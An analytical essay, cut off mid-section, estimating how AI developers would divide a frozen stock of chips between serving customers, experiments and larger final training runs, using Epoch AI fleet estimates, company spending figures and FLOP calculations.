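# How a fixed stock of AI chips would be split between serving users and training frontier models

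## The stock of AI chips and what it is used for

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known families. Companies use them to develop new AI models and to run finished ones for the public. Both uses require compute, which means computing capacity or the work it does. For several years, new chips have arrived fast enough for both uses to grow together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

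Now suppose that deliveries of new AI chips stop, but the installed chips keep running and still have electricity. An agreement between governments could cause this, and so could a war around Taiwan, because TSMC, a company based there, makes nearly all leading AI chips (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Every chip-hour (one chip working for one hour) that a company adds to training would then have to come from some other use. How many chip-hours companies would move to training depends first on how they use their chips today, and outsiders know less about that than they might assume from the usual statistics.

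### One chip, many jobs

Inference means running a finished model. It counts as serving when the output goes to outside users, whether or not they pay. For example, when a chatbot replies to a user, the model reads the request and writes its answer one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

Before releasing a model, a developer uses chips for experiments, data generation and a final training run, which together make up its R&D compute. Many of the experiments are small training runs that test a new design or a new mix of data. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data and thousands of chips must work in sync. Next is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces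 whatever scored well. The model generates these attempts, called rollouts, through inference.

A company can therefore run a lot of inference without serving any users. Some of this inference comes from its own staff. OpenAI's researchers, for example, use coding agents, which are models that write and run software on their own. The value of that use at list prices was doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Statistics on "inference" count this internal use together with chatbot use.

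The same kind of chip can do all these jobs because the arithmetic is nearly the same. In inference, a chip multiplies the input by the large tables of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. In training, it does the same multiplication, measures the prediction's error, and works backwards through the tables to correct the weights, which takes more multiplications of a similar kind. The data centres that Epoch AI tracks may host experiments, training and deployment. Whether chips spread across many serving sites can work together on a single training run is a separate engineering question.

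AI chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper.

The H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure here because serving also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The newest chips have evidently improved more at serving than at arithmetic. Moving an H100-equivalent of new hardware from serving to training therefore probably gives up more serving capacity than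 moving an H100-equivalent of old hardware.

### The size of the stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025, and that roughly 12 to 16 million of these were running. The second figure is lower because chips take time to install. Epoch AI had no direct count of running chips, so it used the total sold as of one quarter earlier (16 million) and two quarters earlier (12 million).

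The evidence on that delay is patchy. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it began earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it, and by late 2025 it said this took only weeks. Such short delays favour the higher number. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also notes reports that overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Chips can spend further time with the firms that assemble servers before a cloud company receives them.

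If deliveries stopped, the running stock would therefore keep growing until companies had installed the chips they had already bought. Based on the end-2025 numbers, that backlog was 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, enough to raise running capacity by between a quarter and two thirds. After that, the stock would slowly shrink as chips failed. Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips, because recent purchases are much larger than old ones and most hardware lasts several years. This simplification works while sales are booming, but it would become less accurate each year after they stopped.

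The stock has grown a lot since. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 grew 2.6-fold over 2026, in line with the rate above, about 52 million would have been sold by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, not a count, but individual data points fit it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of what all the large chip designers had sold through 2025. It is less certain how much of the total is running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its survey of large data centres estimates that the survey covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. An estimate of the world's deployed compute based on that coverage could therefore be off by a factor of nearly two.

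The best breakdown of the chip stock by user is for the end of 2025, so that is still the most reliable date for questions about who would give up what.

### Owners and users

The five large American data-centre operators known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies together just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's middle estimate puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China.

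OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Contracts often run for years (SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes five years as typical), so a developer would not immediately lose its chips if supply stopped. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, have to share their parent companies' chips with other departments.

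Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much AI computing power each of the five best-equipped American developers could use in December 2025. The last column compares the middle estimate with 16 million running H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
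| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent, which agrees with the earlier judgement in May 2026 that together they had less than half. Against the low figure of 12 million running chips, the share would be 51 percent. That is an overstatement, because Epoch AI derives the Google and Meta estimates from chips their parent companies bought, less an allowance for installation, so a longer installation delay would lower those two estimates as well. It seems safe to say that the five had less than half at the end of 2025, though not by a wide margin in the worst case.

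Some of these estimates are firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion for the year, gave a similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's total rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory depend on guesses about each one's share of its parent company's chips.

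The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. These may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, but OpenAI may not be able to switch them to training.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, have been expanding their compute faster than everyone else. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. If the stock of chips were fixed, a developer could enlarge its fleet only through deals like this.

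### Do most AI chips serve paying users?

The world's stock of AI chips is different from the developers' own stock, but people often treat them as the same when discussing how chips are used. They assume that most AI chips are serving paying customers, and a common version of this claim is that two thirds of AI compute goes to inference. If that were true of the developers' own chips, a larger training run would have to cut into the service almost at once.

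The evidence is too thin to support any such fraction for the world. Hyperscalers rent out chips, supply them to their in-house AI laboratories, and use them to run their own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls the ranking of these three uses by size "quite unclear to us". A rented chip may be training a model or answering requests, and rental figures do not distinguish between the two. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. This is an unusually open disclosure, but it is unclear whether "half" refers to electricity, money or operations. The cloud half also combines customers' use of Google's Gemini models with chips rented to firms such as Anthropic.

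Products such as Meta's and Google's recommender systems use many of the remaining chips. These systems choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each person sees, and the larger ones now use the same kind of neural network as chatbots. They serve a very large number of people who pay nothing directly, and they also need training. Estimates of how many chips they use are rough. For example, one estimate that they used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips in mid-2025 comes from offhand remarks on a podcast. SemiAnalysis attributed roughly half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to Meta's AI laboratory, which is broadly consistent with that estimate. Smaller developers, companies that run freely available "open-weight" models, and work on images, biology and robotics also use chips, but nobody has published a count of them.

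Inference could still account for two thirds of the world's AI chips. If the five developers in the table split their 6.1 million H100-equivalents evenly between R&D and inference, about 77 percent of everyone else's chips would have to run inference for the total to reach two thirds of 16 million. That is quite possible, since those chips also run recommender systems and hosted open models, but it is an assumption, and much of that inference would have little to do with paying users of frontier models.

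The premise fails for the developers' own fleets, at least for 2025. According to the reported figures that Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025 and gave a higher share to R&D in 2024. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. DeepMind's split is less clear. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40 percent of all Google's capacity went to DeepMind's training, which would make R&D by far the larger part of DeepMind's use. Epoch AI points out that this estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud business, because DeepMind's training, the cloud business and consumer products together would leave almost no capacity for Google's other internal uses.

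These splits may have changed since. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which presumably means its customers used much more inference. Still, for the leading developers, it is better to start by assuming that half of compute serves users than that two thirds does. That leaves a large amount of compute whose loss would not affect users immediately.

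### What a chip-hour costs, and where it can come from

Renting one H100 on a three-year contract cost about $1.30 an hour in August 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI uses. A developer with such a contract owes the rent whatever it does with the chip, so the rent does not help it choose between uses. The choice depends on the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use the developer gives up. An hour of training costs the developer $4 in lost revenue if the chip could have earned that by answering requests, but little more than the electricity if the chip would have been idle.

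Scarcity raises this cost even when prices in existing contracts stay the same. Epoch AI reported that prices per GPU-hour rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Some deals were far more expensive, such as Google's agreement to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, around three times the rate for long contracts a year earlier. Large blocks of chips at short notice probably carry a premium, so this price doesn't represent the whole market, but it shows how much a chip-hour can be worth to another company. SpaceX also chose to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct rival of its own AI laboratory, rather than keep it for its own use.

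A developer with a fixed stock of chips can take chips from three pools for a bigger training run, and what it gives up depends on which pool it uses.

Using idle chips for training would displace the least other work. Large AI data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, and Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to idle time and maintenance. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's in 2025, the unused 20 to 40 percent would equal 350,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. A developer could recover only part of this, because chips under repair cannot train anything and a service needs spare capacity for its busy hours. Power draw is also a rough measure of use, because a chip assigned to a job uses less electricity while it waits for data. The fleet estimates in the table count available chips without adjusting for how heavily they are used, so the actual amount of idle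 capacity is unknown.

The chips the firm uses for its own experiments are a far larger and better documented pool. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is close to 900,000 H100-equivalents of R&D compute, and in 2024 most of the company's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Moving these chips to a large training run would not affect customers at first. Later, some ideas would have gone untested, and the next model would improve less than it might have.

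Serving was about as large at OpenAI, and it reached around a billion people. A firm that took chips away from serving would immediately lose revenue and have to slow replies or tighten limits, and users might move to a competitor and stay there. It would lose less by withdrawing a chip that serves free users than one that serves a paying business, so the loss from the first chips it took would not be typical of the rest.

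Developers could also bid for chips outside their own fleets, which made up most of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That capacity would still come from the same three pools, because another company would have to give up its idle hours, its experiments or its own service. Meta would ask a high price for the chips that run its recommender systems, which support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year.

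## The view that one training run could grow several-fold without touching customers

A developer that wants a bigger training run without cutting its service has to take the chips from its own R&D compute. One view holds that this would let it train its next model with several times as much compute as the last. The final training run uses only a small part of a developer's chips, and most of its other R&D chips run experiments that could wait. The developer could pause those experiments for three months and give their chips to a single run. Customers would see no difference until the new model came out.

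This version of the view combines findings that researchers published for other purposes. Epoch AI came closest to stating it in full in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It observed that companies had kept building data centres while training runs grew more slowly than before. That left more compute available relative to the size of a run, so growth in training runs could come back "with a vengeance". But Epoch AI expected new chips to keep arriving. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, supplied most of the evidence that final runs take a small share. They were studying what it costs to develop a model and how cheaply a competitor could follow.

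Neither article covers a fixed stock of chips. The claim that final runs could be much larger is an inference from their small size, and it holds only if the chips are available for the whole run and the larger run is worth doing.

### What final runs cost

The most detailed estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from figures that OpenAI showed investors that September and that journalists later reported: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for the amortisation of research compute, which spreads a large bill over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. The total would be $4 billion if the $1 billion were the whole research bill, and $7 billion if it were a quarter of the bill.

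The investor figures included projections for the last months of 2024, so they are not final accounts, but they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and its reported losses. Because OpenAI rented its hardware, the bills from cloud companies cover nearly all the compute it used.

The reports did not separate final runs from other R&D, so Epoch AI estimated their cost model by model. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, helped it estimate the number of chips. The low figures give a cost of $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges, but the uncertainty is large even for this one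 run. For GPT-4o, the first reasoning models and the rest, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and then what they would cost. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute.

To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu divided the number of operations in each model's training by the speed a chip reaches in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. They matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a firm pays for development months before release.

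A chip's actual speed is its peak speed times its utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating rollouts. They then drew utilisation and price at random from their ranges 50,000 times to see how much the answer varied.

Final runs came to 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. This share is somewhat too low because total R&D compute spending still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

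Two estimates of MiniMax's R&D compute are also hard to reconcile. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the twelve-month figure is too low, final runs made up less than 22.6 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute. So it still seems that all three firms used most of their R&D compute for experiments, synthetic data (training text that models generate), and models they never released, rather than for final runs.

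These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that shares of operations would differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments reached half the utilisation of final runs, a final run with 10 percent of the spending would account for 18 percent of the operations. This matters less here than it might seem, because a chip moved from an experiment to the final run would presumably reach roughly the final run's higher utilisation.

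### The part that serves customers

The view also depends on R&D using a large share of the fleet. R&D made up more than half of compute spending at every company with usable accounts.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two | Final runs as share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | no estimate |
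| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The last column comes from Denain and Wu, who use a full-year period for each of the two Chinese firms. The rest of the table comes from Epoch AI.

The Anthropic row is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI took it from press reports of the company's optimistic projections in December 2025. Those reports put "training" at $4.1 billion, and Epoch AI treats this as all R&D compute. It calculated the inference figure from a reported 40 percent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that the whole cost of earning that revenue was inference. Some of that cost probably went to other things, such as payment fees or customer support, in which case the R&D share was higher than 60 percent.

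MiniMax and Z.ai had few customers relative to their ambitions, so their R&D shares are weak evidence about a firm with a billion users. OpenAI is a better comparison, and its R&D share fell from roughly three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. If that trend has continued, the chips a firm could use for training without taking any from customers are a shrinking share of its fleet, though still growing in absolute terms.

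The most direct evidence about a more recent fleet comes from a developer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three ways to track AI development, including the allocation of compute. One of the company's reasons, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

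Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute for safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Within the R&D that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves safety and capability together, as well as the separate compute behind its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse.

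Those percentages divide R&D compute by purpose. They exclude compute used to serve customers and don't separate final training runs from small experiments, so the size of a final run remains unknown. They do indicate that if Anthropic refused to cut safety research to make room for a larger run, only a small part of its R&D compute would be off limits.

They also point to a newer use of the pool, which is running AI agents that do research. On Anthropic's own index, which uses Claude models as graders, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. These agents need inference, which Anthropic presumably counts as R&D compute. If so, a firm that gave every R&D chip to one training run would lose both its experiments and the agents that now do part of its staff's work.

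### Ninety days of a whole fleet

How large a run these chips could support is a matter of multiplication:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's fleet had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, half its 8-bit speed. If the whole fleet worked on one training run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 30 percent utilisation, it would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

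| Share of the fleet | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Growth over a run on a tenth | Equivalent in past growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 170,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | – | – |
| Half (all R&D compute) | 850,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5-fold | 12 to 14 months |
| The whole | 1,700,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 10-fold | 17 to 20 months |

The last column assumes that the compute for the largest training runs used to grow four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figure is fivefold.

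Using Epoch AI's low and high figures for the GPT-4.5 run's chips and duration, the same formula estimates that the run took between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at the high estimate, a tenth of the later fleet could therefore have repeated the run in 90 days or slightly more.

Only the middle row of the table shows an increase that doesn't reduce service to customers. It assumes the even split between R&D and inference that OpenAI reported for 2025, which would allow a run five times larger, equivalent to about a year of past growth. Doubling the run again would require taking chips from inference. Either increase can happen only once. Normally, a developer could expect another fourfold or fivefold increase the following year, but with a fixed stock, a firm that has already put all its R&D chips into a 90-day run has no more to add.

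Training with 8-bit arithmetic could double the FLOP in every row without changing the ratios. Utilisation is a bigger problem when comparing runs by FLOP. Thirty percent is reasonable for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and only 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 10 percent, the whole fleet would produce 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A run that spends most of its chip-hours on reinforcement learning can therefore look small in FLOP even though it occupies many chips.

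The calculation also takes it for granted that 850,000 chips can work on one run, wherever they are.

### A tenth of the spending, a third of the chips

OpenAI's final runs took a tenth of its R&D compute over a year, but a run doesn't last a year. While it lasts, it occupies a larger share of the chips than the annual figure implies. If the fleet stays the same size, the share is easy to work out:

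share of R&D chips during the run = share of the year's R&D compute ÷ fraction of the year that the run lasts

A run that uses 10 percent of the year's R&D compute and lasts 90 days, about a quarter of the year, occupies about 40 percent of the R&D chips while it runs. By stopping all other R&D, the firm could make the run 2.5 times larger in the same 90 days, not ten times larger as the 10 percent figure might suggest. That increase equals seven or eight months of past growth, rather than the year shown in the table above.

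OpenAI was somewhere in between in 2024, because the tenth covered all its final runs that year and they did not all happen at once. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 billion pays for about 285,000 H100s running around the clock for a year. GPT-4.5's 40,000 to 100,000 chips would have been 14 to 35 percent of these, so a run three to seven times as large would have fit. This estimate is crude because OpenAI's fleet grew during the year and included older chips. But it is based on the number of chips in use during the run, which is the relevant figure, and it still supports the claim of several-fold growth.

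Smaller firms may have very little room to expand a training run without taking chips from customers. If MiniMax had done all its final runs in one quarter, they would have used about 90 percent of its R&D chips. It trained several models at different times, so its largest run must have used less than that. Still, a developer with a small fleet already needs much of it to train one competitive model, so the view applies mainly to the largest developers.

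A firm also could not give the whole R&D pool to one training run. During a long run, engineers need some of those chips to test intermediate versions of the model, track down faults and prepare tasks for reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the pool stayed on such work, a run that started with 40 percent of the pool could at most double.

### What a developer would lose with its experiments

Experiments may be what makes a large training run worth doing, though so far they have been treated as something a firm can put off. OpenAI's history is one test of this. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, whereas every earlier GPT generation had used far more than the one before. OpenAI was not simply short of chips, since its projected R&D compute spending had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

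Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to a change in method. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage after it, which includes reinforcement learning. Then researchers found ways to train reasoning models, and extra compute in post-training began to improve performance at least as much as the same proportional increase in pretraining. In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is rough and varies with the benchmark.

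That explains how OpenAI could manage with a smaller run, but not why it chose not to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which might have been better still. Epoch AI says this would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time for, or training data it didn't have. Each post-training experiment also takes more compute on a larger model, because the model has to attempt the tasks repeatedly. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI needed to respond quickly.

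If Epoch AI is right, a shortage of compute for experiments helped keep GPT-5's final run small, and a firm in that position would worsen the shortage by moving experimental chips into the final run. This counts heavily against the simple version of the view. OpenAI's earlier spending on GPT-4.5 is also evidence against it, because that large pretraining run improved performance less than the new method behind o3 did. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes in detail an article in which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares GPT-4.5 with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with a weaker pretrained base. GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss (0.876 against 0.902), which means that it predicted text better, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, while o3 scored 149.

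However, the techniques behind reasoning models were about a year old when GPT-5 came out, and developers were still learning how to use them at scale. For that reason, Epoch AI regarded the pause in growth as temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. A firm that already trusted its method would lose less by stopping its experiments for a few months.

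How much progress is lost by pausing experiments to enlarge one training run depends on how quickly experiments pay off. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, guesses that pretraining methods that became available in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If a year of experiments yields that much, stopping them for one quarter loses a factor of about 1.3, while the run grows at least 2.5-fold. On those numbers a single pause is worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if a year of experiments were worth a tenfold increase, since one quarter's loss would then be a factor of about 1.8.

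The trade gets worse if the firm pauses experiments permanently, because it has no more chips to add after the first large run but would give up another threefold improvement each year. Research progress is also uneven, and the experiments just before a large run may be the ones that keep it from failing. I expect the view to be most accurate for a developer that has tested its method at smaller scale and wants one large run, and least accurate for a developer between methods, as OpenAI apparently was in 2025.

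### The size of runs in 2026

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and that many took far less, as 机器之心 reports. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

Such runs are small relative to Anthropic's fleet. At 30 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 43,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, less than 4 percent of the 1.19 million that Anthropic could use at the end of 2025. If much of the run were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, it would need about 130,000, or 11 percent. Anthropic's fleet has grown considerably since then, as has its spending on compute, which was only $433 million in 2023 according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. On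 this evidence, there was if anything more room for a larger run in 2026 than OpenAI's 2024 figures imply.

Anthropic's explanation for leaving that room unused is that better methods have improved its models more than larger runs have. A wish to avoid regulation is an unlikely reason, because although California and New York attach safety duties to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. In the article that 机器之心 describes, Kaplan judges that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI R&D, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. A developer that believes this would not take compute from its experiments for a larger run, whether or not new chips were arriving.

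A fixed stock would change one part of that reasoning. While fleets grow severalfold a year, a developer that wants a larger run can wait for new chips and keep its experiments going in the meantime. Once deliveries stop, it has to take chips from other work. So a firm's small runs during fast growth are weak evidence of what it would do with a fixed stock.

OpenAI's recent runs are harder to judge. Its pretraining loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest released model. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure excludes reinforcement learning. Better data and methods could explain the fall as easily as more compute, so the lower loss can't confirm Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would need a larger run than GPT-4.5.

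McCandlish's statement covers "most" Claude models, so Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. That would require about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, for 90 days. This share is close to the tenth in the OpenAI example.

Nesov, a commentator, guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain, a run the company has put off until January 2027. That would need about 650,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2 to $3 per hour each. If half of those do R&D, the planned run would use between 57 and 86 percent of the R&D pool, and stopping every experiment would less than double the run's size.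 The fleet will be somewhat larger by January, but if the guess is about right, the room for growth depends heavily on when chip deliveries stop. If they had stopped in early 2026, most of Anthropic's R&D chips would have been outside its final training runs, whereas by early 2027 the larger run could already be under way.

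## The view that paying customers would keep the chips

On this view, a developer with a fixed stock of chips might decide not to enlarge its training run at all, because the chips that answer requests earn the money to pay its very large rent. A training run earns nothing until the model is released, and then it earns much only if the model is better than what competitors are selling by that time. If chip deliveries stopped while demand kept growing, the developer would keep using the same chips to serve customers and might move some research chips to that work.

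The people who make this argument had ordinary shortages in mind, in which chips kept arriving but too slowly. Alderson, who wrote about the shortage of early 2026 on a personal website, thinks that usage limits only delay the problem, and that companies will eventually have to raise prices and customers will pay "a lot more than most expect". Lennart Heim, who used to lead compute research at a RAND centre on AI and security, similarly predicts in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that "eventually market mechanisms solve it: you raise the price". If they are right, a freeze would make each serving chip more valuable over time, and a developer would give up more with every chip it moved to training.

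### Who pays for the research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. Much of the compute went to research, so revenue per dollar of serving compute was far higher.

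Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has committed to years of compute bills, while its customers can leave whenever they like.

A developer that rents could also lose its chips. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". With no new chips coming, companies would bid against each other for existing ones whenever a rental contract ended. A developer that had given up revenue to do a big training run could then be outbid and lose some of its chips.

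This argument has less force over a single 90-day run. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. At its third-quarter rate of spending on compute, that would last more than three years with no revenue, though salaries and other costs would shorten that. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to future capacity, but much of that is for chips that would never arrive in a freeze, and it would presumably not have to pay for them. It could afford to lose a few months of sales, though it might not win the customers back.

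The argument is even weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because their parent companies can pay for research with advertising revenue. It applies best to a developer that rents its chips, has little cash in reserve and needs investors to believe in its growth.

A larger training run can also leave a developer without enough chips to offer the result widely, because a bigger model usually takes more compute per answer. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "a giant, expensive model" and said the company was "out of GPUs", as TechPowerUp reported. Subscribers on the $20 plan had to wait until tens of thousands more chips arrived the following week. Under a freeze, those chips would not have come, and OpenAI would have had to keep the model for its highest-paying customers or take chips from other uses.

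### What companies cut when they ran short

Companies have already had to choose between research and users several times, on a small scale.

The clearest case of compute moving from research to users came in March 2025, when OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT. Many users turned their photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. At one point a million people signed up in under an hour, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI's GPU supply*. By 28 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the demand was "melting" the company's GPUs (Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*). In May, he said that OpenAI had borrowed compute from research and slowed down some features to cope, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*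 reported.

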